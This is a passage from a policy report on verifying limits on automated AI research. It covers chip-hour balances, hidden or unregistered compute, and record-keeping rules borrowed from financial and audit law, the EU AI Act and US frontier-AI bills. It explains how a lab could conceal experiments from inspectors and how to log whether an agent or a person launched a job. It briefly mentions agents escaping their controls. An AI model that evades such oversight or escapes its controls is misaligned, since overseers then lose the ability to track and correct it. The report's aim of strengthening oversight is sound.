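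Power use is a much poorer guide to how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy an operation uses depends on things the lab controls, such as the number format and the chip's voltage. A lab could do its declared work with less energy and put the energy it saved toward hidden work. In the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to the chip's entire declared capacity. The strictest additional checks reduced this to roughly a twentieth of that capacity, still about as large as the gap in the example.

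### Chips outside the registry

A balance covers only the chips on the list, just as a nuclear material balance covers only declared material. If the lab in the example had 5,000 unregistered chips, it would gain 3.6 million chip-hours a month with no change in its accounts. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several groups of about 5,000 chips work together on a large training run.

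One proposal is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Belfield suggests a registry with a unique number for each advanced chip, followed by custody records and random audits. He counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. That should make AI chips easier to track than nuclear equipment, but a new registry would not automatically include chips already sold. In 2023, Shavit put their number in the hundreds of thousands and doubted that governments could locate them all.

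Rented chips need an entry in both the data centre's ledger and the lab's, so that inspectors can compare the two as they compare a shipper's report of uranium with the receiver's.

Small violations of different kinds can also add up. A lab might leave some chip-hours unexplained and use a few unregistered chips. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each kind of violation at half the overall limit.

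### Small experiments

A single overnight experiment of 3,072 chip-hours uses 0.004% of the example lab's monthly supply. About 1,170 such experiments could fit in the remainder of 3.6 million chip-hours. Accounting for idle time and repairs would reduce that number to about 195, but one experiment may be enough to establish that an idea works.

Inspectors can base their thresholds for uranium on the minimum quantity a bomb needs, but AI research has no such minimum amount of computing. Better algorithms also reduce the computing that a given result requires, so a gap in the computing records that is harmless this year may not be next year.

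Other checks designed for large training runs also miss small experiments. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the data that can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips, because a large run needs fast links between thousands. A small experiment fits inside one group, so the restriction would not affect it. Baker and colleagues think on-chip security features and network taps might eventually allow checks on small uses of computing.

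The balance is more useful for checking a limit on the total. If a treaty allowed a lab 8.4 million chip-hours of automated research a month, inspectors could check the limit without finding every experiment. They would need to know that the declared experiments stayed below the limit, that the other jobs were what the lab said they were, and that the remainder was small compared with the limit. In the example, a remainder of 0.6 million chip-hours would mean the lab could have exceeded its limit by up to 7% without using unregistered chips or false labels.

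### The fields a balance needs

| Record | Fields | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Serial number, model, owner, location, dates in and out of service | Calculate the supply of chip-hours and compare the chips with their makers' sales records |
| Job ledger | Job number, start and end times, serial numbers of the chips | Calculate the chip-hours used and find chips with unexplained hours or two jobs at once |
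| Job ledger | Who ordered the job, and who owns the chips if the lab rents them | Match entries between labs and data centres |
| Job ledger | Type of use, including idle, under repair and failed | Separate ordinary losses from unexplained hours |
| Job ledger | Declared operations, and where the code, data, settings, random seed and checkpoints are | Judge efficiency and re-run part of the job |
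| Instrument records | Meter readings, and baseline recordings with their dates and the jobs running | Test entries against physical evidence |

A chip-hour balance cannot show who or what launched each job, so a limit on automated research needs a separate log field for that. It also cannot show what a lab learned from its experiments, or whether the lab received weights or a training method that someone else developed on other chips.

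## What does financial law require firms to keep?

Inspectors could balance a lab's chip-hours only if the law required the lab to make specific entries in its job ledger and keep them for a set time. American stockbrokers have worked under such a law for decades. Their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists the records a broker must make in Rule 17a-3. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the broker must keep each record and how quickly it must hand over copies.

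### What a broker writes down

In the US, Rule 17a-3 (*Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, eCFR) sets out the records these firms must make. The basic record is the *blotter*, a daily list of all purchases and sales, deliveries of securities and movements of cash. Each trade's entry shows the account, security, amount, price, date and name of the other party. Ledgers sort the same trades by customer.

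The broker also writes a memorandum of each order, even if the order never leads to a trade. It shows the terms, any change or cancellation, when the order arrived, when the broker sent it on and, where feasible, when the trade took place. It also names the employee responsible for the account and anyone else who entered or accepted the order. If the order system has no field for that other person, the firm must be able to produce a separate record with the name.

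When a customer lets a broker trade at the broker's own discretion, the firm must mark those orders as discretionary in the memorandum and keep the dated signatures of the customer and the person given that authority.

A lab could keep similar records for its AI agents. In the earlier example, the agent launched its 2:10 a.m. experiment based on a researcher's general request. An entry modelled on the order memorandum would name the agent, mark the launch as the agent's own decision and cite the researcher's request as its authority. The lab would also record jobs that the agent queued and then cancelled.

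### How long a broker keeps it

Rule 17a-4, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (eCFR), requires firms to keep most records for either six or three years. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent of each record in an AI lab.

| Broker's record | Minimum period | Nearest lab record |
|---|---|---|
| Blotters, ledgers, customer accounts, list of where securities are | 6 years | Job ledger, chip registry |
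| Order memoranda, trade confirmations, business messages, bank statements, monthly trial balances | 3 years | Launch records, staff and agent messages, chip-hour balances |
| Terms of a customer's account | 6 years after the account closes | Contracts for rented chips |
| Compliance and supervision manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them | Rules on what agents may do without approval |
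| Minute books and founding documents | Life of the firm and any successor | Board decisions on research policy |

Brokers must keep records in both main classes "in an easily accessible place" for the first two years. The rule does not define the phrase. In *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (2014), the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, interprets it as allowing branch records to stay at the branch if the firm agrees to send them to its main office on request. After two years, brokers can move records to slower storage, but they must still furnish copies promptly until the retention period ends. They must be ready at all times to produce any electronic record immediately.

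Financial law's six-year and three-year classes would work badly for a limit on automated research. Firms must keep the blotter, which shows that a trade took place, for six years, but after three they may discard the memorandum naming the person who ordered it. If labs copied this division, an inspector in the fourth year could see that a job had used 3,072 chip-hours but not whether a person or an agent had launched it. Labs should therefore keep the launch entry for as long as the ledger line it explains.

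### Messages about the "business as such"

A broker must also keep every message that relates to its "business as such". The rule has used that phrase since 1961 without defining it, according to *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026), a review of the SEC's plans by the law firm Sidley. Since 2022 the SEC and FINRA have nevertheless imposed over $1.1 billion in penalties on firms that failed to preserve business messages sent outside their official channels.

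A duty to keep everything "relating to automated research" would lead to the same dispute, with the lab deciding which messages qualify. Rule 17a-3 avoids this for trades because an event triggers the record. When an order arrives, the broker writes a memorandum. A lab's scheduler could likewise log every job, whatever its purpose.

The financial rules may also change. The SEC listed changes to the message rule as "deregulatory" in its 2026 agenda, and on 30 November it told the White House that it might soon propose lighter record-keeping for investment advisers, as Corso (2026) reports in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*. Advisers must now keep messages for five years and brokers for three. The industry association SIFMA wants three years for both, arguing that "no rationale exists" for the longer period, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping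 rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. A government that wants labs to keep messages for longer should expect the same objection, and would need to justify the period by how often inspectors come.

### Arthur Andersen and the shredded Enron papers

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. As the trouble became public, Andersen told its staff to follow its document retention policy, which required them to destroy papers. According to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, the firm knew that an SEC investigation was imminent and that the SEC would want those papers. CaseBriefsCo's *Arthur Anderson Llp v. United States*, a summary for law students, reports that 89 employees heard the advice to follow the policy at one training meeting, including ten from the Enron team.

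In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the court fined the firm $500,000 and put it on probation for five years. By the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, the firm had lost nearly everything and some 28,000 of its employees were out of work (New England Biz Law Update, 2005).

The court's reasons matter for anyone drafting a record-keeping duty. It found that the trial judge had let the jury convict Andersen on too little. Under the ruling, which Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* summarises, a firm breaks the witness-tampering statute only if it is conscious of wrongdoing and has a particular official proceeding in mind. The parties had also disputed whether an informal SEC investigation was an "official proceeding", one of the questions in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United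 States in Opposition*. The court did not decide whether Andersen had behaved properly in every respect. But it accepted, as Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory Too Little Too Late* explains, that retention policies are common, that firms adopt them partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that a manager may tell staff to follow a valid one.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added

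Congress had not waited for the Supreme Court. In July 2002 it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose section 802 created two new crimes.

One provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly alter, destroy, hide or falsify a record with the intent to obstruct any matter within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency (CCH, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, 2002). The crime extends to acts in contemplation of such a matter, so a prosecutor does not have to show that a proceeding had begun.

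The other requires accountants who audit listed companies to keep their audit papers for five years, with up to ten years in prison for a wilful breach. The SEC also proposed five years for its own rule, but its *Final Rule* settled on seven to match the auditing standards then in preparation. The rule covers the papers that form the basis of the audit, plus any memoranda, correspondence and electronic records that staff created, sent or received in connection with the audit and that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data (SEC, 2003). Compliance Week's *SEC Approves PCAOB Standard for Audit Documentation* traces the seven-year requirement to the shredding at Andersen.

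A lab that deletes its job logs after 90 days is in a position like Andersen's before 2002, since it sets its own rules on what to keep. If the law set a minimum retention period, an inspectorate would only have to show that the logs were missing, rather than prove what the staff intended when they let the deletion run.

The crime of destroying records may also not cover treaty inspections, because it protects matters before American departments and agencies, and an international inspectorate is neither. If a US agency were also responsible for the limit on automated research, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is for safeguards at some civil nuclear plants, destroying logs to mislead international inspectors would probably obstruct that agency's work too. Other countries would need their own laws against destroying records.

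### The experienced-auditor test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up to oversee the auditors of listed companies, requires auditors to keep papers that an outsider can follow. Under *AS 1215*, its standard on audit papers, an experienced auditor "having no previous connection with the engagement" must be able to understand what work the auditors did, when and how much, what they found and what they concluded. The papers must also show who did the work and when they finished, and who reviewed it and when.

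The PCAOB adapted the test from the rules for auditing government bodies. Auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had long reviewed such audits without taking part in them. According to the explanatory appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004), some accountants argued that only a senior partner with many years' experience could understand a whole audit file. The board instead chose a reader who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry. For a lab, the equivalent would be a machine-learning engineer who knows the field but has never seen the lab's code or heard its project names.

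Applied to the 2:10 a.m. experiment, the test would demand the following.

| What the reader must find | In the record of the experiment |
|---|---|
| Nature of the work | The old and new training code, and the idea the agent was testing |
| Timing | Start at 2:10 a.m., end at 8:10 a.m. |
| Extent | 512 chips, 3,072 chip-hours, and every version the agent tried |
| Evidence and results | Data, settings and checkpoints, with the scores of the new and previous runs |
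| Conclusion | The agent kept the change, with its reason |
| Who did the work | The agent's model and session, the account it used, and the researcher who set the task |
| Who reviewed it, and when | The researcher and the date, or "nobody" |

The scheduler's log would fail this test on its own, since it covers little beyond timing and the number of chips. The last row matters most for a limit on automated research. An empty field there would be ambiguous, so the schema should make the lab enter "nobody" when nobody looked. Auditors can finish their reviews at any time before the audit report comes out. If a treaty required a person to approve each experiment in advance, the record would also need the approval time, to compare with the launch time.

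Accountants complained that the test would force them to write down every conversation and passing thought. The PCAOB answered that they need not record each interim conclusion. They may also discard superseded drafts, duplicates and notes of preliminary thinking, but not information that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant issue. In a lab, the equivalent of that contradictory information would be the failed attempts. If an agent tried 30 versions of a change and kept one, the other 29 used most of the computing, but a tidy file would leave them out.

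Writing a full account of each of several thousand experiments would be a heavy burden, but labs could borrow a shortcut for repetitive work from AS 1215. An auditor who checks a regular sample of invoices can record the starting point and the interval, for example every 40th invoice beginning with number 452, instead of listing each one. Similarly, one record could cover 200 runs that differ only in a single setting, provided it gives the setting's range and steps and the job ledger still has a line for each run.

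### What missing papers should imply

The PCAOB first proposed adopting a California rule that presumes undocumented audit work was not done unless the auditor proves otherwise. After objections, it dropped the formal presumption but kept much of its effect. An auditor whose papers are incomplete needs other persuasive evidence that the work was done, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

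Presuming that undocumented work never took place hurts an auditor, but it would help a lab hiding an experiment that breaks a research limit. A treaty would instead have to treat chip-hours without an adequate record as restricted research until the lab shows otherwise. Inspectors could apply this rule only where a chip-hour balance had shown that the hours existed. Separate ledger entries for idle time and failed jobs would protect honest labs.

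AS 1215 also requires auditors to close the file within 14 days of releasing their report, down from 45 in the 2004 version, and then keep it for seven years. After it closes, they may add documents but not remove any, and each addition must show its date, its author and the reason for it. If an AI lab closed the record of an experiment 14 days after the run, a note the researcher wrote the next morning would be part of the original record. The lab could still add an explanation the week before an inspection, but inspectors would see the date it was added.

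### Clocks and timestamps in EU law

European Union rules go further than American ones in recording who made a decision and exactly when. Under the EU's 2014 regulation on markets in financial instruments, known as MiFIR, investment firms must keep data on all their orders and transactions available to the regulator for five years. Their transaction reports must identify the person or computer algorithm inside the firm responsible for the investment decision, and the one responsible for carrying out the trade. European regulators have therefore collected for years, in a fixed format, roughly the information that a limit on automated research would depend on, which is whether a person or an algorithm made a decision.

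Trading firms also have to synchronise their clocks with Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). EU technical rules issued in 2017 allowed a high-frequency trading firm's clock to differ from UTC by at most 100 microseconds. The tolerance was one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for voice trading. Firms had to be able to show how their clocks traced back to UTC and exactly where in their systems they applied timestamps.

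That last requirement would prevent a common confusion in a lab's logs. An agent requests a job at one time, and the chips start and stop at others. If the chips are busy, a job requested at 2:10 might start at 5:00, and a single field called "time" could mean either. Universal time avoids another ambiguity, because 2:10 a.m. occurs twice in Paris on the October night when the clocks go back.

Labs wouldn't need microsecond accuracy for their job ledgers. An error of one second on 512 chips amounts to 0.14 chip-hours, and inspectors could still match jobs to power readings. The tolerance matters more for ordering events. If two clocks may each be wrong by a second, inspectors can't tell which of two events came first when their timestamps are less than two seconds apart. With a millisecond tolerance, that window shrinks to two milliseconds. Agents that exchange thousands of messages may act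 within the same second, so agent sessions would justify the stricter standard.

### Who could contradict a lab's records?

Timestamps and clear files make a false record harder to write, but a stronger check on brokers is that other organisations hold records of the same trades. Suppose a broker sells 1,000 shares for a customer and later deletes the entry. The buyer's broker has the purchase in its blotter, under the first broker's name. The customer has a confirmation, and a bank has a record of the payment. Exchanges and clearing agencies must keep their documents for at least five years, under a rule in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 17. Commodity and Securities Exchanges*. Firms also report their orders to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that the SEC wants to bring under its direct control, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the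 Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). To hide the sale, the broker would need several other organisations to falsify their records. Customers also have a motive to complain if a statement is wrong.

Most of a lab's research has no such outside party. In the 2:10 a.m. example, the lab owns the chips, the scheduler, the code store and the agent. If it deletes its records of the experiment from all of them, no other company has an entry that contradicts it, and no customer has lost money. This is the main reason a lab's records deserve less trust than a broker's, even if both follow identical rules.

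Other companies hold records that correspond to some of a lab's entries. Chip makers and data centres keep their own ledgers, and business customers receive invoices for their use of a model. Answering users' requests took more than half of the declared chip-hours in the earlier month's balance. Invoices could support part of that share, but not the requests from free users or the lab's own staff. Each chip-hour that outsiders confirm reduces the number a lab could use for hidden research.

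If a lab rents its chips, their owner can serve as the missing counterparty. Under Rule 17a-4, an outside company that holds a broker's records must give the SEC a written undertaking. The company must agree either to let the SEC examine the records and to furnish copies or, if the broker can reach its electronic records without help, not to impede the SEC's access. SIFMA wants to abolish these undertakings. It calls them a "major hurdle" for brokers that want to use cloud services and notes that the SEC has rarely, if ever, used one. The case for requiring them is stronger for a lab, because the cloud company would keep its own log of the lab's computing jobs as well as storing the lab's records. A cloud company that had invested in the lab would be a less independent source.

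### Rules that work without a counterparty

Several of the brokers' duties would work just as well in a lab, because they depend only on the firm itself. Each of a broker's offices must keep a list of people who can explain its records "without delay". An inspector faced with millions of log lines would need such a person more than an SEC examiner does. A broker with electronic records must file a signed promise from a senior executive or an unaffiliated third party to hand over the records if the firm fails to do so. When a count of securities differs from the ledger, the broker must record the difference and its date. A lab could likewise record differences between its chip registry and a count of its chips.

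A broker that leaves the business must still keep its records until each retention period ends. AI labs merge, close and sell off teams, and a limit based on the previous year's computing would be hard to enforce if a lab's logs were lost in a takeover.

Rule 17a-4 addresses software changes in its section on reports of unusual activity in customers' accounts. A broker may reproduce such a report on request instead of storing it. If its computer system has changed since the original report, the broker must explain each change that affected the report, and if it can no longer reproduce the report, it must supply the parameters it originally used. Labs change their training code far more often than brokers change their reporting systems. An inspector who re-ran an old experiment and got a different result would need a similar list of changes to tell whether a software update or a false entry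 caused the difference.

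## What must AI developers already record and keep?

American stockbrokers have to record every order they receive, but AI laws mostly require developers to produce documents about finished models, such as a description of the training method or a summary of safety tests. Would any of these laws have made the lab log the agent's experiment at 2:10 a.m., keep the log and show it to an outsider?

### High-risk systems in the European Union

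The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most explicit logging rule. It covers *high-risk* systems, which include AI used to rank job applicants, mark exams, assess credit or assist police, and AI safety components in regulated products.

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system has become dangerous or changed substantially, and let its maker and users monitor how it works. The maker chooses which fields to log, except in systems that identify people at a distance, such as by comparing faces on camera with a police database. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. An investigator could use this log to find out who confirmed a match. An inspector at an AI lab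 would similarly want to know who approved an experiment.

Three other articles set the retention periods.

| Article | Who keeps the record | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) | Technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration that the system complies | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
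| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months |
| 26 | Deployer (the organisation that uses the system) | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months |

The words "under its control" matter when two companies share a system. If recruitment software runs on the employer's own servers, the employer probably has the logs and must keep them. If it runs in the provider's cloud, the duty falls mainly on the provider. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month period.

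National authorities can ask the provider for its documentation and, if they give reasons, for the logs. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this applies yet. An amending law postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, the rules will not cover most of the work inside a lab, because an agent that edits training code is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

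### The EU's code for general-purpose models

Frontier labs have more duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. Labs have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

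A lab can show that it complies by following a code of practice that outside experts drafted for the Commission, or by other means. Following the code is not conclusive evidence that a lab has met its legal obligations.

The code includes a standard form for describing a model. The introduction to the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* (2025) says the form lets labs compile the information the Act requires "in a single place". The form covers the model's architecture and size, its licence, the training method and the reasons for choosing it, the datasets, and the computing and energy used. It also marks who should receive each item.

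Labs complete the form before they release a model in the EU and update it when the model changes. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, they must keep previous versions of the form until 10 years after the release. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can request any item it needs for its work. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to the information meant for them within 14 days, unless the lab has a legitimate reason for delay.

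This form comes closer to a common schema than any other document that labs must now keep in Europe. But it describes a model and reports only the total computing used, and an inspector couldn't tell from that total which experiments led to the model or whether people or agents launched them.

### Five years, ten years and an open question

Labs with the most capable models have further duties under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*. Under the Act, the *systemic risks* of these models are those with a large impact on the EU market or on public health, safety or fundamental rights.

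Measure 9.4 requires labs to keep what they gather about a serious incident for "at least five years from the date of the documentation", or from the date of the incident if that is later. If an incident happens on 10 January 2027 and the lab writes its last document about it on 1 June, it must keep that document until at least June 2032.

Measure 10.1 requires labs to keep descriptions of the model's architecture, its place in larger AI systems, the safety tests with their results, and the safeguards for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. A lab could satisfy this by describing each test in detail and then delete the transcripts. Anthropic found its January incident in the summer of 2026 only because it still had the transcripts.

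Under the same measure, labs must keep track of the processes and key decisions behind their risk assessments, so that they can prove to the AI Office that they followed the code. They need not keep this information in one medium or place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks. The measure gives no separate retention period for this evidence. A lab could therefore leave it spread across emails, chat channels and project files, and some of it might be deleted automatically before the AI Office asks for it.

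According to the explanation of the incident rules, relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented by the time Signatories become aware" of an incident, so labs need to document it beforehand. The same reasoning would apply to inspections of automated research. But the resulting duty is about incidents, so it doesn't cover an overnight experiment that goes to plan.

The code also requires safety test results to be reproducible, meaning that other researchers could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. One suggested way to show this is to give the AI Office enough of the test data and code. This could lead labs to keep more than a description of their tests, because a lab that wants to use this method in three years has to store those files now.

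### Models that a lab never sells

The most important models for a limit on automated research may be those that only the lab's own staff and agents use. The code partly covers these models, because labs must consider the models they are developing or using when they write their safety frameworks, and "use" includes the lab's own use. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a possible source of systemic risk.

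A lab following the code therefore has to consider whether its model could automate research, and would normally have a written assessment of this. The assessment describes what the model can do in tests, but would not include how many experiments the model launched in the lab last month.

A lab must keep the documentation for ten years from the day the model goes on the market. A model that stays inside the lab has no such date. One of the AI Act's introductory recitals also suggests that the rules for general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Whether an agent that improves the lab's next commercial model is "essential" to a product is debatable.

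The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include refusing a document request or supplying misleading information. The code carries no penalties, since a lab can comply with the Act in another way.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law on frontier AI safety. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. About every three months, they must also send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

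The law lets a developer redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages from its published documents, but the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. Without this rule, a developer could delete the hidden text, and nobody could later check whether the redaction was justified. The rule does not cover the files the developer used to write the documents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not provide for inspections.

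A lab whose agents ran 4,000 experiments in a quarter might report, in its summary to the Office of Emergency Services, that staff had assessed the risk of agents escaping their controls as low. The lab would not have to send a list of the experiments, or even make one.

New York came closer to requiring developers to keep raw material. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required them to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. That would have been much stricter than requiring them to keep a description, because outsiders can repeat a test only if they have its inputs, settings and scoring method.

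The March 2026 amendment appears to have removed the duty. Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendment rewrote it along the lines of California's law, requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

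Illinois has since passed a frontier safety law of its own, SB 315. A bill in Congress could soon override parts of all three.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

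The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into tiers. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is *large* if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a *very large* developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

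| Company | What it must keep | Minimum period | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Text it redacted from a publication | 5 years from publication | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who gets an unredacted copy |
| Large | Report of the yearly outside audit | As long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus 5 years | The Under Secretary and the Attorney General, with redactions |
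| Very large, and its verifier | Reports of independent assessments, with supporting materials | 5 years after the assessment | The Under Secretary and the Attorney General, unredacted |

The middle row is hard to reconcile with the one above it. Officials would be entitled only to a redacted audit report, but the company would have to publish that report and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions.

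A large developer would have to give auditors "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" that they reasonably need, but it could restrict note-taking and copying and require them to work on its premises. If the developer later deleted the logs the auditors had examined, only their report would be left. By contrast, accountants who audit listed companies have to keep their own working papers.

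The audit would also be limited to checking whether the company followed its own safety framework, and auditors could ask for records relevant to that question. If the framework had no rule on agents launching experiments, auditors would have little basis for asking who launched the one at 2:10 a.m.

At least every six months, an independent organisation licensed by the Under Secretary would assess whether a very large developer's safety measures were adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. The developer and the organisation would both keep the report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring raw logs. If the organisation had checked 300 job logs to reach its conclusion, those would presumably count as supporting materials, and the developer could discard the rest.

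Very large developers can face fines of up to $1 million a day for denying their verifier access, but the list of violations that carry this fine omits the duties to keep the supporting materials and to show them to officials. The Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance, but a court order can't restore deleted logs. The omission may be a drafting mistake, since the bill does provide for fines if a developer fails to keep its yearly audit report.

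### Machine-readable reports

Before or when releasing a frontier model, a developer would publish a report on it with the results of its risk assessments. The bill requires the "summaries" in this part of the law to be machine-readable, so that others can check claims about models more easily. It does not include a schema, but the Under Secretary could prescribe formats for reports and submissions.

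Without a prescribed format, two labs could each publish a valid machine-readable file with different field names and units, and a program written to read one would fail on the other. Code 10 avoids this problem in nuclear accounting because the IAEA fixed the labels and permitted values. The Under Secretary could do the same for AI reports, but only for what the bill requires companies to publish or submit, which does not include job logs.

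Like California's law, the bill would require a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. It would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to state the facts behind such an order in writing. An order could allow a lab to use a model only under specified safeguards, such as human approval of each experiment. To check whether the lab complied, officials would need the same launch and approval records that treaty inspectors would need.

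### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a package combining it with other AI bills. Trahan's office told Saxena that the Frontier Act would put the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

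By the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also add disclosure and audit duties on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

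That addition would matter more for record-keeping than anything in the July text. If verifiers had to audit automated research, the logs they relied on would become supporting materials, and the lab would have to keep them for five years. Whether this happens depends on the wording and on whether Trahan also closes the gap in the penalties.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill. Trahan's version would then start in a House where her party sets the agenda.

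A second bill, the American AI Security Act, was introduced on 10 November. Before releasing a powerful model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to it and to information about its training and safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. A model that a lab kept for its own research would not trigger a review, because the review depends on a planned release.

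### A blueprint with records of automated research

The proposal that deals most directly with records of automated research is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. The law would apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

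ARI's blueprint bases its reporting system on US securities law, under which listed companies file a financial report each quarter (Form 10-Q) and a separate report soon after major events (Form 8-K). Labs would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research. If automation changed materially between reports, they would have to file another within four business days of discovering the change.

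The reports would cover four categories of activity and include figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing that goes to autonomous work in each category. Labs' own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaced, could only supplement these figures. Regulators would set the subcategories and the rules for measuring them, so that the law could still apply as labs change how they build AI.

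In the earlier month's balance, the lab used 8.4 million chip-hours for research experiments. If agents had run 6.3 million chip-hours of those experiments on their own, the lab would report a share of 75%. To calculate that share, it would need a job ledger that recorded whether an agent or a researcher launched each job. ARI's reporting rule would therefore indirectly require labs to record a field that many logs lack.

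To check a treaty limit in chip-hours, inspectors would need the totals as well as the share. If the lab doubled its research computing to 16.8 million chip-hours and the share stayed at 75%, its agents would be using 12.6 million, twice as many as before.

Labs would also report how well people oversee the automated work. ARI proposes several conditions for meaningful oversight:

- people can and do step in before an AI system's output enters the lab's wider work;
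- the amount and speed of that output leave a supervisor enough time to assess each action;
- the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- the review rules keep decisions under real human control.

Labs would also state what share of the output that AI agents produced on their own had been examined by people. Suppose agents ran 4,000 experiments in a quarter and researchers looked at 400 of them, or 10%. An examiner could check the 400 against the researchers' notes, but the total would be easier to falsify. If the lab left 2,000 experiments out of its count, the reported rate would double to 20%. To catch this, the examiner would need a log line for every experiment and a chip-hour balance to show that none was missing.

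ARI would require labs to keep internal records, which the regulator or an accredited outside examiner could inspect if a report raised questions. Labs would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to retain the required records, but not for a truthful disclosure in itself or for errors they found and corrected in good faith.

This combination covers all four duties, which are to make the records, keep them, report from them and open them to inspection. But ARI doesn't specify how long to keep them. It also leaves regulators to work out most of the details of what to measure, and they would probably have to decide which logs support each figure.

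ARI would let the whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The case for acting early is that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so good reporting becomes harder to set up as the need for it rises.

### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord, in which six companies made a pledge on internal controls and outside auditors, is weaker than any of the bills. It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no fine.

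The accord could still affect which records companies keep. Auditors who start work in early 2027 will want evidence that a company's controls worked in the preceding months. If a company says that staff approve every agent's access to a large group of chips, an auditor would ask for a sample of the approvals. Companies that hadn't logged them would have to start, or accept an unfavourable finding. Each company would decide with its auditors what to log, so the six sets of records might not be comparable.

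### Does any law require logs of internal research?

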